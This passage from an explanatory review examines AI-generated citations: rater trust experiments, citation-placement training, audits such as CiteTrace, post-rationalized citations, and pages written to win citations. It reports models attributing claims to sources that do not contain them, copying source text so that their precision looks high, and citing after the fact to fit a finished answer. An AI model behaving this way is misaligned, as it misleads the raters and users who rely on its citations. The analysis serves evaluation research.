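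Colored markings on sentences had more influence. Another group saw orange markings on sentences for which Google had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. In half of the cases, they also saw green markings on sentences for which it had found content that agreed. The markings lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and orange alone lowered it by a further 0.34 compared with orange and green together. People evidently respond to a visible warning even when they ignore a broken link, so an interface for raters could flag dead links, much as the debate software flagged unverified quotations. However, the orange markings lowered trust in whole answers, and a warning is useful only if it lowers trust in the claims that deserve less trust.

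### Training models to cite where people want it

A rater's time is limited, so it matters which claims come with evidence. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked people which of two sentences needed a citation more. The sentences came from Wikipedia, where editors had tagged them for problems such as being vague, doubtful or full of jargon. The researchers sorted these tags into eight categories. After removing faulty items, they had 2,596 pairs, judged by 402 people.

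People preferred medical statements to those in every other category, choosing them over vague statements 75.9% of the time. Language models agreed with the human choices at most 62.7% of the time, and the smallest model did no better than chance. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed, and 62.7% may be close to the best any model could do.

The largest Llama model overrated sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed", choosing them 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people, perhaps because it had seen so many such tags in training. Most models underrated sentences with numbers. People chose these 61.9% of the time and Mistral Small 48.0%, although GPT-5 came close to people at 61.6%. This gap is unfortunate for raters, because a number is one of the easiest things to check against a quotation.

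Ando and Harada then trained five models on half of the pairs, using direct preference optimization, and tested them on the other half. Relative to each model's starting level, agreement with people rose by 11.8% for the smallest Llama model, 9.1% for the next size up and 9.7% for Mistral Large. It fell by 1.6% for the largest Llama model and 0.2% for Mistral Small. The smallest model started at about 50%, so its gain brought it to roughly 56%, still below the largest Llama model's level before this training.

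The training covers only where a citation should go, so a model could learn it perfectly and still attach a useless source. Separating placement from support also has an advantage, because raters can mark the claims that need evidence before they see any, so the look of the references cannot sway them, and then judge whether the evidence supports those claims. A single vote for the better answer mixes these two judgments with everything else that people like about it.

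## Audits of citations in deployed systems

An audit tests the citations that a deployed product attaches to its answers, whereas in most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose or controlled the evidence that people saw. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers send the same questions to every system within a few weeks, because search results change.
2. They split each answer into statements and record which citations belong to each one.
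3. They fetch the cited pages.
4. People or a language model judge whether the pages support the statements.

How researchers split answers into statements affects the results. The sentence "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two claims, and a page about glass cups supports only one. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, treated each whole sentence as one statement because there is no clear definition of a single claim.

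### Citation recall and precision

Their audit used two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The answer in the table is invented.

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry runs daily from April to October. | A | A gives these dates | Yes |
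| The crossing takes 40 minutes and costs £12. | B and C | B gives only the time, C only the fare | Yes |
| Dogs travel free. | A and D | A doesn't mention dogs, D is about another ferry | No |
| The last boat leaves at six. | None | – | No |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. The answer contains five citations, and the formula for precision is

precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*,

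where *N* is the number of citations, *F* is the number that fully support their sentence, and *P* is the number that support part of a sentence which no single citation covers but all its citations together do. Here *F* is 1 (page A in the first sentence) and *P* is 2 (pages B and C), so precision is 3/5, or 60%. If page C had given both the time and the fare, page B would not have counted.

An answer can easily score well on one measure and badly on the other. If the answer's only citation were page A for the first sentence, its precision would be 100% and its recall 25%. If it cited every page on the web for every sentence, its recall would be high and its precision close to zero.

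Liu and colleagues expected a citation for every statement about the world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. The same answer could score higher under WebGPT's rules, which exempted common knowledge.

### The 2023 audit

Between late February and late March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search products that answered in prose with citations. The questions ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay topics from the entrance examination of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged the answers by Rashkin and colleagues' standard for support and rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed.

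| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat, which rarely cited anything, pulls the average recall down. The other three products averaged 65%.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness and conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. The four pairs of averages in the table give the same correlation, so it appears to rest on four data points. The product with the most precise citations seemed least useful, but the correlation is weak evidence about individual answers.

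The researchers' explanation is that products can achieve high citation precision by copying from their sources. Bing Chat's wording was the closest to its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of *society*, it copied statements about biological evolution. These statements were supported by the cited pages but did not answer the question. A developer who rewarded citation precision alone could therefore produce a system that copies relevant-looking text.

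### CiteTrace

The largest recent audit, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), examines which sources models cite as well as whether those sources support the models' answers. Its dataset, *CiteTrace*, uses 11,200 questions, 400 from each of 28 communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The researchers chose communities where a good answer takes expertise and where companies have a reason to influence it, such as medicine, personal finance and home improvement. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they sent the questions to ten models from five companies, instructing them to search but not telling them how to cite. After removing pages they could not fetch and text they could not evaluate, they had 761,495 pairs of a citing passage and a source.

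GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each pair three scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

| Score | What it compares | Example of a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | What the question asks for and what the page is meant to do | A promotional page cited for a plain fact | 5.1% |
| Suitability | The page's subject and the kind of publisher | A personal blog on a medical subject | 27.1% |
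| Fidelity | The citing passage and the text of the page | A claim that the page does not contain | 30.6% |

For alignment and suitability, the judge only sorted questions and pages into categories, and the score came from a fixed table that experts had checked. A wiki or forum scores 5 on programming, where Stack Overflow is an accepted authority, and 1 on medicine. The suitability table uses the subject of the page, not the subject of the question, so a cooking blog scores 4 even if the model cites it to answer a medical question. A careful blog and a careless one on the same subject also get the same score.

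The judge rated the fidelity of each citation on five levels and found 61.2% supported. In 7.1% the answer stated the claim more strongly or broadly than the source did, and in 1.1% the source argued the opposite. In another 6.1% the claim came from a part of the page about something else, and in 24.5% the judge could not find the claim on the page. Seo and colleagues describe 30.6% of citations as distorting their sources, but that figure includes only the last two groups, so it excludes citations to pages that argue the opposite. Counting all four groups, 38.8% of citations fall short of full support.

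The difference between the 61.2% and the 74.5% from 2023 does not show that citations have become worse, because the two audits used different questions, products and judges, and the older one gave credit for partial support. CiteTrace also has no measure equivalent to recall, because it checks only the citations that are present. A sentence without a citation, such as the one about the last boat, would not affect any of its scores.

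### "Fabricated" claims that are true

CiteTrace labels a claim "fabricated" when the judge cannot find it in the source, even if the claim is true. In one example, Grok, xAI's model, correctly described the internal layers of YOLO v1, an image-recognition program, but the tutorial it cited did not contain those details. A rater who opened the page could tell that the citation was bad but not whether the claim was true.

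Another example casts doubt on the label. GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die. The judge gave it the lowest fidelity score, and Seo and colleagues describe the figure as the model's own calculation. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, a death rate of 0.63%, so the figure follows from the source, like the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* films. The 30.6% therefore includes at least some valid inferences, and models that calculate or combine facts may be penalized most.

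### The trade-off between fidelity and suitability

The table lists the models from lowest to highest rate of fidelity failures. The last column gives the share of answers in which at least one citation failed on any of the three scores.

| Model | Citations per answer | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Answers with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
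| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 6.8 | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
| Sonar (Perplexity) | 11.4 | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 8.8 | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 9.0 | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
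| GPT-5 mini | 6.4 | 44.8% | 14.2% | 89.7% |

Models with fewer fidelity failures tend to have more suitability failures. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media, but the judge often could not find its claims on the cited pages. Claude Haiku took 12.8% from official institutions and 31.8% from blogs and social media, and usually reported what its sources said accurately. One Haiku answer on why people should not exercise after giving blood followed a fitness app's blog almost word for word.

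This may be because blogs often address the user's exact question, whereas an official page may give only the facts a model needs to work out an answer. But the trade-off is avoidable. Perplexity's two models use the same search system, and the reasoning version's fidelity failure rate was 16 points lower, while its suitability failure rate was only 1.5 points higher.

The trade-off between fidelity and suitability is slight for individual citations. Based on the overlaps that Seo and colleagues report, about 6.6% of citations failed on both, compared with the 8.3% (0.306 × 0.271) expected if the two failures were unrelated. About half of all citations failed on at least one.

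Differences in how the researchers extracted the citing text may also contribute to the pattern. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers' software took the two sentences before each citation marker. If the marker belonged only to the second sentence, an unrelated first sentence could make the citation fail. For Anthropic's models, the paper says the unit was a field called "cited_text". The documentation for Anthropic's web search tool defines this field as up to 150 characters of the cited content, which would be the source's words and not Claude's. If the judge scored that field, it compared the source with itself, and Claude's low failure rate would mean little. The passage about giving blood supports this reading because it matches its source apart from a capital letter, but it runs slightly over 150 characters, and elsewhere the paper describes the unit as part of the answer.

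### How to read the headline figures

The share of answers with at least one failure depends heavily on how many citations an answer has. The two Claude models had nearly the same failure rates per citation, but Sonnet cited more than twice as often, and 89.5% of its answers contained a failure compared with 71.3% of Haiku's. If each citation failed on fidelity independently with probability *f*, an answer with *n* citations would contain at least one such failure with probability

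1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

For Sonnet, with *f* = 0.131 and *n* = 12.7, this gives 83%. The observed figure was 62.9%, probably because bad citations cluster in certain answers and because the number of citations varies. A developer could lower this measure by having the model cite less, which would leave raters with less to check.

According to the paper's abstract, up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but the introduction gives the figure as up to 90%. The detailed results support the higher figure, with 96.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, but this is a share of answers, not users.

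Seo and colleagues also attribute 88–96% of the variance in citation quality between the ten models to the company behind each model. But by the paper's effect sizes, which model wrote an answer explains less than a tenth of the variation among individual citations on any of the scores. A rater therefore learns little about a particular citation from knowing that a product's citations are good on average. Each company supplied both the models and the search system, so the audit cannot separate their effects.

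### Missing pages and a single judge

Seo and colleagues retrieved only 58.3% of the distinct web addresses, which accounted for 63.2% of the citations. Retrieval failed for 67.9% of forum and question-and-answer pages, many of which block automated visitors, but only 19.6% of news pages, so the missing pages were not a random sample.

The researchers call their failure rates conservative lower bounds. This is plausible for suitability in medicine, where forums score badly, but forums score well on programming. About a quarter of the missing addresses led to PDFs and other office documents, and the researchers acknowledge that leaving out official reports and research papers makes suitability look worse than it is. For fidelity, nobody knows whether the missing pages supported the claims that cited them.

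Addresses that did not work for anyone made up 14–16% of the citations from Google's two models and 2–5% of those from the other models. GPT-5 cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a US government report, at an address that had gone offline in June 2025. The report is an excellent source, but a rater who followed the link would not have found it.

The judge's fidelity labels matched the majority verdict of three people on 90.5% of 200 test items. That is good agreement, but an error like the one about COVID-19 deaths could recur many times among the 761,495 pairs without showing up clearly in a sample of 200. All ten models came from spring 2026 or earlier, and Seo and colleagues warn that the rankings could reverse within a quarter.

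### Medical answers

Errors matter more in medicine, and researchers have audited medical answers separately. The best-known tool, SourceCheckup, automatically checks how well language models cite medical references. According to Seo and colleagues, the 2025 study behind it found that up to 90% of medical answers were not fully supported by their sources. An answer fails this test if it contains even one unsupported statement, and the 90% figure is the worst result.

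In CiteTrace, 38.3% of citations to pages on medicine, law and finance failed on suitability, compared with 21.1% for other subjects. Part of this gap comes from the scoring table, which gives every kind of source at least 3 on everyday matters, shopping, travel and working life, so citations on those subjects cannot fail.

On one medical question, all ten models correctly distinguished fish oil from cod liver oil and concluded that ordinary fish oil contains almost no vitamin A. None of the six citations from the Claude models failed on fidelity, but both of Gemini 3 Flash's did. A rater who compared only the answers would have seen no reason to favor either the Claude models or Gemini 3 Flash.

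### Why an audit cannot predict a rating

Neither audit observed a rater deciding whether to accept a claim. The workers in the 2023 audit had the cited page open and were told to look for support, and CiteTrace's judge received the page's text automatically. People often don't open links, as the trust experiments found, so a rater may never discover that a claim is missing from the page. The audits also did not record whether the claims were true.

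Suppose an audit finds that 30% of the citations from each of two systems fail. In the first system, the failed citations accompany true claims, like the one about YOLO, and in the second they accompany false ones. Both systems get the same score, but a rater who overlooks the failures accepts false claims only from the second system. If the rater instead notices the failures and rejects the claims, the only mistake is rejecting true claims from the first system.

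CiteTrace's questions, answers, labels and source URLs are public, so researchers could check whether a sample of the claims is true, then show those claims to raters with and without the citations. That would show how the failure rates relate to the quality of ratings.

### Whether the source shaped the answer

A citation can pass every check for support even if the model did not use the source to produce its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. For example, if a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a retrieved page that states it, the citation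 is correct but not faithful. The output would be the same if the model had used the page, so nobody can tell the difference by reading it.

Researchers therefore have to change the documents and observe the effect. One test is to alter the relevant fact in the cited document. If the document influenced the answer, the model should change its answer or find the fact elsewhere. Another test is to add irrelevant text, which should not affect the citations as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Cohere's Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents.

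1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five short Wikipedia passages, with citations.
2. The researchers took a phrase that had a citation, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They added the bare phrase to the end of a different document.
4. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited that document for the phrase.

The result depended on which document ended with the phrase. The model cited a randomly chosen document in 12% of cases (116 of 936), a document it had considered relevant but had not cited in 57%, and a document it had cited for something else in 55%. These percentages cover only cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

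The test shows that matching words can attract a citation even when they add no information. The paper's summary makes a broader claim, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The researchers report no control in which they asked again without planting anything, so some of the new citations could reflect normal variation between runs. They also tested only one model, on very short statements.

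A rater who only wants to know whether the passage establishes the claim can ignore faithfulness, as with GopherCite, which answered first and quoted second. Faithfulness matters when the rater also infers from the citation that, for instance, the model consulted the evidence before deciding. The discount calculated earlier for selective evidence applies to a passage that the model looked up to fit a finished answer. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where documents can be too complex for a simple check of support. A rater who cannot follow a court judgment may trust that the model worked from it, but a post-rationalized citation gives no grounds for that trust.

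### Pages written to win citations

Publishers have long adapted their pages to rank well in search engines, and some now adapt them to be cited in AI-written answers, a practice called generative engine optimization. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) tested which features of a page help it get cited. All three work for the software company Sprinklr, where they tried out a checklist for marketing teams based on their results, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such changes work.

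The researchers started from 100 product reviews and replaced the brand names with invented ones. GPT-4o wrote pairs of versions that differed in one feature, such as whether the review gave a price. The researchers gave six language models a question and both versions, presented as the only results of a web search, and recorded which version each model cited first. They ran 252,000 trials and balanced the order of the two versions, except when testing the effect of order.

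The models strongly preferred pages that were on topic, gave a price, carried a recent date or came first in the list. They also tended to cite confident wording before hedged wording. For GPT-5.2 the odds ratio was 4.75, so in a typical pair it had about an 83% chance (4.75 / 5.75) of citing the confident version first. Supporting evidence and the absence of contradictions also helped, but layout made little difference.

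Some of these preferences serve readers, who benefit from prices and evidence. Others are easy to exploit. The two versions in the date test differed only in being dated 2026 or 2019, and a publisher can easily change a date. With a false date, a rater would lose a warning that the source is out of date. The preference for confidence is also a problem, because careful authors hedge when the evidence is uncertain. If the model doesn't cite the careful page, restoring the text around the quotation won't help the rater, because the missing qualifier was on the uncited page.

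The experiment exaggerates the likely effect of wording. The hedged version in the published example is clumsy, saying that a vacuum cleaner "might possibly deliver cleaning". Real search results also contain more than two pages, and those pages differ in many ways at once. Vishwakarma and colleagues did not use a live search engine or test false claims, so they did not measure how often manipulation succeeds in practice.

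CiteTrace documents cases in which a commercial product cited a seller. For example, when asked whether probiotics protect people who swim in dirty water, Perplexity's Sonar cited the blog of a company that sells probiotics. Sonar attributed the claims to "commercial sources", but the cited page was about swimming pool chemicals and did not contain those claims. Company pages made up between 19% and 24% of each model's citations. These findings do not show that the companies wrote their pages to attract AI systems.

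A page written for this purpose can pass most of the checks auditors use. For example, an accurate summary of it scores 5 on fidelity. A medical claim on a company's own website would fail on CiteTrace's suitability score. But a news article with a named author and a date scores 3 on medicine, which counts as a pass. An advertisement that looked enough like one could also pass, unless the judge recognized its purpose and lowered its alignment score.
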